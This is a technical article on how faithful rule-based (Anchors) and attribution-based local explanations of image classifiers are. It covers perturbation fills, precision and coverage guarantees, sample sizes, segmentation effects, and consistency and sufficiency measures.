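# Evaluating the faithfulness of rule-based local explanations for image classifiers

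## Rules as explanations of single image predictions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number, usually a probability, for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest number becomes the label. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar, and the network returned 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The label was "electric guitar", which is wrong, and a user cannot tell from the three numbers why the network made this error.

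A local explanation is an attempt to say why a classifier made one particular prediction. It describes the classifier's behaviour only on that picture and on pictures close to it. Many methods treat the classifier as a black box, submitting altered copies of the picture and recording how the output changes. The result is usually a heatmap, which gives every part of the picture a score, but a smaller family of methods produces a rule instead. The rule is a claim that the classifier will almost always return the same label while a few specified parts of the picture are present. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known of these methods, in which a rule is called an anchor if its claim holds.

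### Superpixels and their replacements

A rule about single pixels would be unreadable, so these methods first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A common algorithm for this is SLIC, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as a form of k-means clustering. SLIC spreads cluster centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to a nearby centre that resembles it in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. This reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred patches. Explanations often use far fewer. For example, the code in Seldon's *Anchor explanations for ImageNet*, a tutorial for the open-source library Alibi, sets SLIC's target to 15 superpixels.

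The picture then becomes a list of ones and zeros, one per superpixel. A one means that the superpixel shows its original pixels, and a zero is supposed to mean that it is absent. But a vision model needs a full grid of pixels, so something has to replace the missing ones. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call the removal of a superpixel "ill-defined" for this reason. Researchers have not settled on a replacement. Ribeiro and his co-authors used grey in 2016, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) blurs the absent patches, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) paints them in a reference colour.

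The colour used to fill hidden segments can decide the result. Sokol and Flach took a picture that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid every segment but one. The probability was still 77% when they filled each hidden segment with its own average colour, but fell to 9% when they used black. A rule that named only the visible segment would therefore have looked sufficient with average colours but probably not with black. Average colours barely change segments that are already almost uniform, and small colour differences between neighbouring segments preserve the picture's edges, so the classifier could still recognise the dog. Black removes more information, but using it assumes that black does not favour any class. This is only one picture, so it doesn't show how often the fill colour makes such a large difference.

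### Rule precision and coverage

Write $x$ for the picture and $f(x)$ for its label. A rule $A$ is a set of conditions joined by "and", each of the form "this superpixel shows its original pixels", and $A(z)=1$ when an altered copy $z$ meets all of them. The perturbation distribution $D$ is the recipe for making altered copies: how often to replace a superpixel, and with what. $D(z|A)$ is the same recipe restricted to copies in which the rule holds. Ribeiro and colleagues then define

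$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbb{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right].$$

Rule precision is the share of altered copies satisfying the rule that keep the original label. Coverage is the probability that an altered copy drawn without restriction satisfies the rule. A rule is an anchor if it holds for $x$ and its precision is at least $\tau$, which the Anchors paper sets at 0.95. Among the rules that meet these conditions, the method selects the one with the largest coverage. It estimates precision from samples because the exact value can't be computed for an arbitrary classifier.

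The definition needs the preference for coverage because a rule that names every superpixel allows no change, so its precision is always 1 even though it explains nothing. The empty rule is the opposite extreme, since it applies to every copy and has coverage 1. According to Seldon's *Anchors*, a page of the Alibi documentation, an empty anchor means that the label hardly ever changes, whatever the recipe does to the input.

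In a hypothetical image of 20 equal superpixels, a dog occupies numbers 1 to 6, with its head in 1 and 2, and the other 14 are background. Suppose the recipe keeps each superpixel independently with probability 1/2, the default in Seldon's reference page for the image version of the method, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image*. The rule {1, 2} applies when both head superpixels are kept, so its coverage is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The rule {1 to 6} requires all six to be kept, so its coverage is 1/64. A rule naming two background superpixels would have the same coverage as {1, 2}, because coverage under this recipe depends only on the number of superpixels in the rule.

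Coverage has a different meaning for tabular data, where the sampling draws on real records. Seldon gives the example of an income classifier with the anchor "never married and own child" and coverage 0.13, which means the rule applies to about 13% of the sampled people. The 1/4 for {1, 2} is the share of scrambled copies of a single photograph that the rule applies to, and doesn't measure how many other dog photographs it would fit.

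Precision also depends on the recipe, and in a more misleading way. Suppose the classifier in the example predicts "dog" exactly when the whole head and at least one of superpixels 3 to 6 are visible. The table compares two recipes. One keeps each superpixel outside the rule half the time. The other covers everything outside the rule, which is how Ribeiro and colleagues describe their procedure for images.

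| Rule | Coverage when each superpixel survives half the time | Rule precision, same recipe | Rule precision, everything outside the rule covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 1 | 15/64 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1/4 | 15/16 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| {1 to 6} | 1/64 | 1 | 1 |

The head alone has a precision of 15/16 (about 0.94), because all four body superpixels are missing in only one copy out of 16. This is just below the 0.95 threshold, but the head would count as an anchor with a threshold of 0.9. Under the harsher recipe, the same rule fails every time. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees "precision 0.94" without the recipe will probably think the head is nearly enough by itself, when this classifier always needs at least one body superpixel as well.

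### Rules and heatmaps

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as dividing a single prediction into contributions, one number per feature. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) does this with superpixels as the features. It fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the coefficients as scores.

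For the invented dog, such a formula would give the head superpixels high scores and the four body superpixels lower ones. It could not express that only one body superpixel is needed and that it can be any of the four, because a linear formula adds up contributions as if they were independent. The rule {1, 2, 3} means that the label stays if these three superpixels are kept, which can be tested directly and could turn out to be false. The rule also already picks out a region of the picture, whereas a heatmap does so only after someone chooses a cut-off.

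Ribeiro and colleagues argue for rules mainly because readers can tell when a rule applies. In their text example, LIME gives the word "not" a positive score in a favourable film review containing "not bad", which may mislead a reader who then applies that score to a review containing "not good". The anchor {"not", "bad"} doesn't invite this error because it applies only when both words are present. Rules do badly in another of their examples, an income prediction with a probability of 0.57, close to the classifier's tipping point. The anchor needed conditions on nine of the person's twelve attributes, and they concede that LIME's scores may be the better choice in such cases. A rule also doesn't rank the parts it names or show which parts count against the label. These limitations follow from the form of a rule, so they apply to images too.

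### The beagle prediction

The Anchors paper illustrates image classification with one example, a photograph that the Inception-V3 network labelled "beagle". Ribeiro and colleagues divided the photograph into superpixels and computed an anchor, which consisted of various parts of the dog. They then laid other pictures over everything outside the anchor and showed some of the composites to which the network gave a "beagle" probability above 90%. These composites show parts of the beagle under water, in the sky and joined to a human body.

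From this they inferred that the network "focuses on various parts of the dog to determine its breed", and that features a person would think essential to a beagle, such as legs, are less essential to the network. The claim about legs is safer, because one legless composite that scores above 90% is enough to show that the network can do without them.

The anchor shows that certain patches were enough to keep the label when other pictures covered the rest of the image. Saying that the network "focuses on" those patches claims more, because the composites do not show whether it relied on them in the original photograph, where it could also use the rest of the dog and its surroundings. The composites also do not show how often the label changed, because the paper prints only those in which it stayed the same. For this image, the paper reports no rule precision beyond the general threshold of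 0.95.

The composite images are also unlike ordinary photographs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin call the perturbation distribution "quite unrealistic" here, and they write that image perturbations gave some insight but "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images". They chose the pasted pictures deliberately. Their workshop paper from two years earlier, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), argued that random pictures make for more robust explanations than grey or dark patches, but offered no measurement to support this. It showed an anchor for a "zebra" prediction that held for about 95% of random replacements and required neither four legs nor a head. The problem persists with newer networks. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) reports that methods that alter inputs still produce images far from anything in the training data,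 and that models often return invalid outputs on them. A confident "beagle" prediction for a dog's ear pasted into the sky may therefore be weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary photographs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The beagle rule is easy to accept because it refers to the dog. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* why being easy to accept is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. They separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reaches its prediction, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. They were writing about language systems, but the distinction doesn't depend on language. An image rule is plausible if it names what people regard as good evidence for the label, and faithful if the classifier works as the rule claims.

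Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a second program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound right, but they need not reflect how the model they are supposed to explain works. The equivalent for images would be a program that names the dog's superpixels whenever the label is "dog", even if the classifier relies on the grass.

In the opposite case, from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. For a husky in the snow that the classifier had called a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation is faithful because the classifier did rely on the snow, even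 though snow is absurd evidence for a wolf. The explanations also helped people judge the classifier. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. LIME produces scores, but a rule based on the same snow would be faithful for the same reason.

Superpixel rules cannot faithfully explain some classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", which a rule about the presence or absence of superpixels cannot express. *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining in words the predictions of classifiers that combine images and text, contains a similar case. One of its explanations suggests that a model may have relied on a picture being black and white, whereas the human-written explanation mentioned black clouds. A rule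 method would still return a set of superpixels for such a picture, and the set might well look sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They also reject human-provided labels as a test, since these encode what the model should do. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), experiments on image classifiers with a planted shortcut found that the fidelity of heatmap explanations could not be inferred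 from their plausibility.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that anchors are faithful "by construction". This is nearly true relative to the perturbation distribution, because a rule that failed too often on the altered copies would not have passed the threshold. But they call these copies bizarre themselves, and the user of a classifier wants to know about the unaltered photograph. This leaves open what would count as evidence that a rule is faithful.

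## What the precision guarantee of an anchor covers

Ribeiro and colleagues present faithfulness "by construction" as an advantage over LIME. LIME produces scores even when its linear formula fits the classifier poorly, and the scores don't show the poor fit. The anchor search accepts a rule only after a test in which the label stays the same often enough on altered copies of the image that satisfy the rule. The value of this test depends on how strict it is and which copies it uses.

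### The search for a rule

An image with 20 superpixels has $2^{20}$ possible rules, a little over a million, since each superpixel is either in the rule or out of it. Testing them all would take far too many calls to the classifier, so Ribeiro and colleagues build rules one superpixel at a time. They start with the empty rule. In each round, they try adding each remaining superpixel to the current rule, estimate the precision of the resulting rules and continue with the best one. The search always ends, because a rule that includes every superpixel has a precision of 1.

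The classifier in the invented dog example needs the whole head (superpixels 1 and 2) and at least one body superpixel (3 to 6). The recipe keeps each superpixel that isn't in the rule with probability 1/2. In the first round, {1} and {2} each have a precision of 15/32, or about 0.47, while a single body superpixel has 0.25 and a single background superpixel 0.23. If the search continues with {1}, then {1, 2} reaches 15/16 in the second round. This is just short of 0.95, so the search goes to a third round, where {1, 2, 3} reaches 1.

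In practice, the search must estimate each candidate rule's precision from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like trying to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull tests the classifier on one altered copy that satisfies the rule. The result is 1 if the classifier returns the original label and 0 otherwise. They use the KL-LUCB algorithm (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, 2013), which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of every candidate.

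At each step, KL-LUCB selects the rule with the highest estimated precision so far and, among the others, the rule with the highest upper bound. It draws one more copy for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the precision of the chosen rule is then within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's.

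A search that follows one rule at a time can't undo a bad early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the $B$ best rules of each round and extends all of them. With 20 superpixels and $B=10$, the second round compares 145 different pairs of superpixels. The search stores a rule if its lower bound passes the threshold and its coverage is higher than that of the best anchor so far. It drops candidates whose coverage is no higher, because adding superpixels can't increase coverage.

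Ribeiro and colleagues use a threshold of 0.95, a beam width of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$. They left it to future work to test how sensitive the results are to the last three. The tolerance doesn't loosen the threshold, because the search keeps sampling a candidate until 0.95 lies outside its two bounds. But after each round the search can keep a rule up to 0.1 less precise than the best one, so the final anchor may contain more superpixels than necessary.

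Choosing by coverage does little to narrow the options for images. The rules {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 6} are as precise as {1, 2, 3} and have the same coverage, since each names three superpixels. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that with text, too, several anchors may meet the criteria when a prediction is easy, and that the official code picks one at random. *A Sea of Words* (2022) reports this for neural networks that classify text. Neither paper tested images, but the cause of the tie isn't specific to text. A user who sees {1, 2, 3} can't tell that superpixel 5 would have done as well as superpixel 3.

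### The number of samples behind a guarantee

Suppose that someone fixes one rule in advance and draws 59 altered copies that satisfy it, and that the classifier returns the original label for all 59. If the rule's true precision were 0.95, the chance of this result would be

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485,$$

and with a lower precision it would be smaller still. A rule with a precision below 0.95 would therefore pass this test less than once in 20 attempts. This is the meaning of "95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.95". With 58 copies the chance is 0.051, which is slightly too high. If the label changes on one copy, the test needs 93 copies instead of 59.

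KL-LUCB reaches the same number by another route. Let $\hat p$ be the share of agreements in $n$ samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the algorithm the first part of its name, measures how badly a true precision of $q$ would fit that share:

$$d(\hat p,q)=\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}.$$

The lower bound is the smallest $q$ for which $n\,d(\hat p,q)\le\beta$. A larger $\beta$ gives more confidence and a wider interval. If every sample agrees, $d(1,q)=-\ln q$ and the lower bound is $e^{-\beta/n}$. For a single rule, $\beta=\ln(1/0.05)\approx 3.0$, and the bound passes 0.95 at $n=59$. Rules with precision close to the threshold need many more samples. If the label stays the same on 96% of the samples, the lower bound passes 0.95 at about $n=2{,}700$.

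These figures apply to a single rule chosen without looking at the results. A search compares many rules, and some will do well by luck. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true precision just under 0.95, and each is tested on its own 59 copies. Each candidate has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so a search that returns any rule that passes would return one with precision below 0.95 about 63% of the time.

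The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 of them, each gets 0.05/20, $\beta$ rises to about 6.0, and a rule needs 117 agreements in a row. Covering all $2^{20}$ rules at once would require 329 agreements. The required number rises slowly because $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) divides the error similarly in the proof for its variant of the algorithm, allowing $\delta$ for the best of $n$ candidates and $\delta/(n-1)$ for each of the others. The bounds must also allow for repeated looks at the data, because a search that samples until a rule passes gives a weak rule many chances to pass.

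Ribeiro and colleagues' guarantee applies to the choice of candidates at each step of the search. If each of three steps has a 5% chance of a wrong choice, the chance of at least one wrong choice can be as high as 15%.

Software can also be less strict than the paper. The defaults in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module* are $\delta=0.1$, a tolerance of 0.15 and a beam width of 1. That beam width brings back the one-rule-at-a-time search that Ribeiro and colleagues had tried to improve on. At this $\delta$, 45 agreements in a row would be enough to support the precision guarantee for one rule fixed in advance. The same page warns that when no rule can meet the threshold, the code returns the best one that misses it. The page attributes this to how the method bins numerical features. That cause doesn't apply to images, but a user should still check the reported precision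 before calling the result an anchor.

### The copies behind the guarantee

More samples make the estimate of a rule's precision more exact, but they don make the altered copies more like photographs. Precision is defined relative to the distribution $D$, so the guarantee applies only to copies drawn from $D$. Testing whether the rule also holds on natural images requires other images. The guarantee also covers only the predicted label, so a copy counts as an agreement if "dog" is still the top class, even if its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.35.

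Seldon's code can fill an absent superpixel with its own average colour or with the pixels at the same place in another image. In an invented example, a photograph shows a dog on a lawn and a rule names the superpixels of the dog's head. With average colours, the classifier still labels 198 of 200 altered copies "dog". The estimated precision is 0.99 and the lower bound for a rule fixed in advance is 0.96, so the rule passes. With pieces of other photographs, the classifier labels only 151 of 200 copies "dog". The estimate is then 0.76 and the upper bound 0.82, so the same rule for the same prediction fails.

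Both results are correct. Copies filled with the average colour still show a dog's head on something like grass, because the average colour of lawn is green, and the classifier may be using that green. Copies filled with other pictures lose the grass but gain new objects. If a pasted picture contains a cat, "cat" may outscore "dog" even though the head alone would have been enough on an empty background. A failure under this fill can therefore mean either that the named region is insufficient or that the filling competes with it, and the precision doesn't distinguish between the two. Plain colours can also add evidence. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of a green patch that suggests the class "grass".

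A generative model can fill the gap with plausible content, but this content has faults of its own, especially when little of the image is left. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a version of LIME that changes only the fill, because it argues that LIME's grey patches produce unrealistic images. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared three fills in tests that rank heatmap methods by removing pixels. With a generative network, artefacts appeared when 90% of the image was missing. A fill that estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added noise was more stable. Compared with a fixed colour, it also brought the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first closer to those from removing the least relevant first. These experiments tested heatmaps, but the precision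 of a short anchor faces the same difficulty because most of the image is open to replacement.

A classifier could even exploit the difference between altered copies and ordinary photographs. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that Slack and colleagues found LIME's altered samples to be distinctly different from training data and warned that adversarial classifiers can mislead such methods. In principle, the same attack works on anchors. A classifier that recognised altered copies and used the dog's head only on them would get a precise rule about the head, whatever it did with ordinary photographs.

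This dependence on the perturbation method also explains the caveat in the Anchors paper that its image perturbations do not allow explanations to be compared across images. Filling superpixels with their average colours hardly changes a clear sky but turns a crowded street into blurred blocks. A dog in front of the sky might therefore get a rule of one superpixel and a dog in the street a rule of five, even if the classifier uses the two dogs in the same way. The lengths of the rules would then partly reflect the backgrounds. Precision or rule length averaged over a set of images has the same weakness, so such averages should at least be reported with the fill and segmentation used.

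### The effect of segmentation

Segmentation comes before sampling and determines which rules are possible. *LIMEcraft* notes that superpixel algorithms ignore the meaning of objects and sometimes put different objects into one segment. If a dog's ear and the fence behind it share a superpixel, a rule can include both or neither, and taking more samples will not separate them.

The evidence on how much the choice of superpixels matters comes from methods that score segments, mostly LIME. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried several superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Quickshift, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite for their superpixels, agreed least with the regions that people had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. A choice made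 before anyone queries the classifier can therefore change which regions appear to matter. The study doesn't show which explanation was more faithful, because agreement with people measures plausibility.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of methods for segmenting an image, sampling and hiding segments, and calculating each segment's influence. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three older networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They scored each heatmap by how much higher the classifier's probability for its original label was when they hid the least influential pixels first than when they hid the most influential first. A higher score means the heatmap ranks the pixels better. For LIME, replacing a grid of 49 squares with about as many SLIC superpixels raised the average score from 15.0% to 17.4%.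 Keeping the grid but replacing LIME's formula with that of any of three other common methods changed the score by less than one percentage point. Pihlgren and Främling filled hidden areas with plain colour throughout, so their results give little evidence about the effect of the fill, but they cite earlier work in which the ranking of explanations depended on it.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* gives more recent figures for a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages. The study repeated LIME with new random samples and measured how closely the segment rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings. The average was 0.43 with Quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.93 when the segments were boxes around printed text. Some of this difference probably comes from the number of segments, because a plain grid of 16 rectangles, which ignores page content, reached 0.98. But a stable explanation isn't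 necessarily accurate. In a test that revealed segments in LIME's order, starting with the highest-ranked, the text boxes scored 0.76, the grid 0.59, SLIC 0.37 and Quickshift 0.08.

The text boxes also revealed that the network was using identification codes printed on the pages as a shortcut. These codes are a known flaw of the dataset, and explanations based on superpixels often obscured the network's use of them. An anchor would have the same problem, since it can name a code precisely only if some segment contains the code and little else. With poor segments, the search could still return a rule that passes at 0.95, but the rule would name a large patch in which a reader might never notice the code. None of these studies computed anchors, so the size of the effect on rule precision is unknown. Segments that follow the outlines of objects are another option, but they have their own problems.

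### The original tests with tables and questions

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors predict what a classifier does on new inputs. They trained three kinds of model on each of three tabular datasets: income, repeat offending and loan default. They computed explanations for one set of records, and simulated users used them to predict the model's output on a separate test set. When an anchor applied to a test record, the simulated user predicted the anchor's label and was right in 93.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. Simulated users who applied LIME's linear formula to every record were right in 65.7% to 81.0% of cases.

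The second figure is for a careless user, since LIME's formula is supposed to hold only near the record it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore simulated a more careful user, who used LIME only when its formula gave a probability above a cut-off. They used the test data to choose a cut-off that made LIME as precise as the anchors. LIME then covered more records than anchors in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and fewer in the other four. A real user couldn't choose the cut-off this way, and it ranged from 67% to 91%. The advantage of anchors is thus that a user can see where they apply. The experiment doesn't show that anchors describe more of the classifier's behaviour.

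The anchors' precision fell slightly below 0.95 for two of the three models of repeat offending, at 94.8% and 93.4%, even though the altered inputs for tables closely resemble the test data. The recipe for tables fixes the conditions in the rule and takes the rest of the row from a real record. Image recipes have no such link with real inputs, so the small gap for tables does not show how large the gap is for photographs.

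For the user study, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Participants saw some of a model's predictions and then tried to predict its output on new cases, before and after seeing explanations. They could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used the tabular data on income and repeat offending, and two used a system that answers questions about a picture. The table gives the share of attempted predictions that were correct and the share of cases participants attempted.

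| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, one LIME explanation | Correct, one anchor | Attempted, one LIME explanation | Attempted, one anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Repeat offending | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Questions about picture 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about picture 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

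With one anchor, participants attempted fewer cases and were nearly always right. They also took 13 seconds per prediction on the income task, compared with 28.5 with LIME. But LIME did equally well on the repeat offending task after one explanation, and on the income task accuracy fell to 87.4% with a second anchor, slightly below the 89.9% for two LIME explanations.

None of these experiments tested image classification. In the two tasks with pictures, the picture stayed the same and the anchors consisted of words from the question. For example, the anchor "What" meant that the system would give the same answer to almost any question beginning with that word. Participants never saw a rule made of superpixels or had to predict the label of a photograph. The paper's only example of an image rule is the beagle.

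### Later repairs and speed-ups

*Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) changes how the tabular version of the method divides numerical columns into ranges and how the text version alters sentences. Both changes affect the quality of the rules, but neither applies to superpixels.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) included images in *MAnchors*, which aims to speed up Anchors, since Anchors spends most of its running time sampling altered copies. MAnchors stores short, imprecise rules from earlier explanations. When a new photograph resembles a stored one, it replaces each superpixel in the stored rule with the most similar superpixel in the new photograph. It then adds superpixels in the usual way until the rule passes the threshold. For example, a stored rule about one cat's ears can be the starting point for explaining a photograph of another cat.

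For a YOLOv8 image classifier tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs from ten categories, the average time per explanation fell from 61.3 to 31.9 seconds, and the number of samples fell by 47%. The largest gain was on text, where explanations of a Llama 3 language model became almost nine times faster. The main discussion of rule quality also concerns Llama, where precision stayed nearly the same while the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. The results for most other models are in an appendix figure.

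Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about image rules. Yu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, although the original paper used 0.05. Under the formula in both papers, a $\delta$ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule's precision reaches 0.95. For a single rule fixed in advance, ten agreements in a row would be enough. The stored rules may also influence which of several equally good anchors a user sees, since the search now starts from superpixels that resemble those in an earlier picture. The explanation of a photograph could then depend on which photographs came before it. Yu and colleagues shuffled their test images once and didn't report whether another order would have produced different rules.

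## Whether a rule holds on other images

A user who learns that a dog's head was enough for the label "dog" will probably expect the same label for another photograph that shows a dog's head. A rule's precision on altered copies can't confirm this, because all the copies come from one photograph. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposed testing explanations on other inputs, drawn from the data the classifier receives in practice.

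### Consistency and sufficiency

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for an input $x$, as before, and let $e(x)$ be the explanation a method gives for that label. The distribution $\mu$ describes which inputs occur in practice. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, a classifier names the landscape in a photograph. It labels one picture "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra".

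Consistency is the probability that another picture with the same explanation also has the same label:

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\right].$$

Sufficiency takes in every picture to which the explanation applies, even if the method explained that picture differently. If $A(x',\pi)$ means that explanation $\pi$ applies to $x'$, then

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[f(x')=f(x)\mid A(x',e(x))\right].$$

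A picture with a zebra and a baobab tree might get the explanation "contains a baobab tree". The picture doesn't affect the consistency of "contains a zebra", but it does affect that rule's sufficiency, because it contains a zebra. Averaging either measure over $\mu$ gives a score for the whole method.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ a great deal. Suppose a classifier labels 20 pictures "savannah", and the explanation for each is "contains a zebra". Another 30 pictures show zebras in a zoo, but these are labelled "city" and their explanation is "contains a fence". The zebra explanation has a consistency of 1, because all 20 pictures that received it have the same label. Its sufficiency is only 0.4, because just 20 of the 50 pictures with zebras are labelled "savannah".

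Consistency also measures how well someone could guess an image's label from its explanation alone. It equals the accuracy of a person who guesses by copying the label of a random image with the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the best possible guesser makes at least half as many errors as this person. With a consistency of 0.9, the best guesser would be wrong in 5% to 10% of cases.

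For anchors, sufficiency is rule precision with inputs drawn from $\mu$ instead of the perturbation distribution. The two distributions are very different for images, so an image anchor with a precision of 0.95 has no guaranteed level of sufficiency.

Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors for a 38-year-old farm worker in the income data. The anchor found with a precision threshold of 0.5 applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and the classifier gave 7,049 of them the same label, so the sufficiency was 0.95. The anchor found with a threshold of 0.95 had a sufficiency of 0.98 but applied to only 1,690 people. The method chose the looser anchor as the explanation for 2,364 people and the stricter one for 53. Everyone within each group had the same label, so the consistency was 1 for both anchors. The stricter threshold raised sufficiency only slightly and left far fewer repeated explanations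 for measuring consistency.

### Estimating the measures from a sample

Nobody knows $\mu$ exactly, so Dasgupta and colleagues estimate both measures from $n$ sampled inputs. For consistency, let $N_i$ be the number of inputs in the sample with the same explanation as $x_i$. For sufficiency, let it be the number to which the explanation of $x_i$ applies. Let $M_i$ be how many of these have the same label as $x_i$. Both counts include $x_i$ itself. The estimate is

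$$\hat m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,N_i>1}\frac{M_i-1}{N_i-1}.$$

The formula subtracts 1 from each count because every input agrees with itself. For example, suppose four photographs have the same explanation, and three are labelled "dog" and one "wolf". Each dog photograph agrees with two of the other three and scores 2/3, while the wolf photograph scores 0, so the average is 0.5. A fifth photograph whose explanation no other photograph shares has nothing to be compared with. It scores 0 and lowers the average to 0.4, even though there is no evidence that its explanation is wrong.

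The estimate is therefore too low when explanations seldom repeat. If an explanation applies to a share $q$ of all inputs, the chance that it applies to at least one other input in a sample of $n$ is $1-(1-q)^{n-1}$, and the expected score is multiplied by this factor. In a sample of 1,000, an explanation that is always right and applies to one input in 1,000 would score 0.63 on average. If it applied to one in 100,000, it would score about 0.01.

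Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this with decision trees that served as both classifier and explanation, so the true value of both measures was 1. For a tree with 64 possible explanations, very few records were enough for an accurate estimate. For a tree with 2,048, the estimate did not reach 0.9 until the sample had 4,300 records. They also proved that a sample proportional to the number of different explanations is always enough, but this bound is very cautious. For a mean squared error of 0.01 with 2,048 explanations, it requires about 14 million records.

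Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can reliably measure consistency or sufficiency when every explanation is different, and they call such explanations unverifiable. Their proof compares two explanation methods on an infinite set of inputs, half with each of two labels. The first method gives every input its own explanation. The second divides the inputs into pairs with opposite labels and gives both members of a pair the same explanation. A finite random sample will almost never contain both members of a pair, so the two methods look identical in any test, even though the first has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the second has 0.5.

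### The experiment with film reviews

Their main comparison used a linear classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 80% of 10,433 reviews and used the rest to compare four ways of choosing the words that explain a label. The table gives averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Words given as the explanation | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Uniqueness |
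|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Anchors did better than naming the first word, which has nothing to do with how the classifier works, and worse than reading the weights directly, which is impossible with a black box. This ranking makes sense, but the figures are hard to interpret. Naming all the words has a true score of 1 on both measures, for the same trivial reason that a rule naming every superpixel has a precision of 1. The estimate, however, is 0 because no two reviews share all their words.

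Anchors score 0.61 partly because some of them applied to no other review in the sample, so the score doesn't mean that anchors fail on 39% of the reviews to which they apply. The uniqueness column can't be used to correct for this. Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as the share of reviews whose explanation was unique, but then the consistency in the first row, where uniqueness is 0.50, could be no higher than 0.50. The column probably shows the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews.

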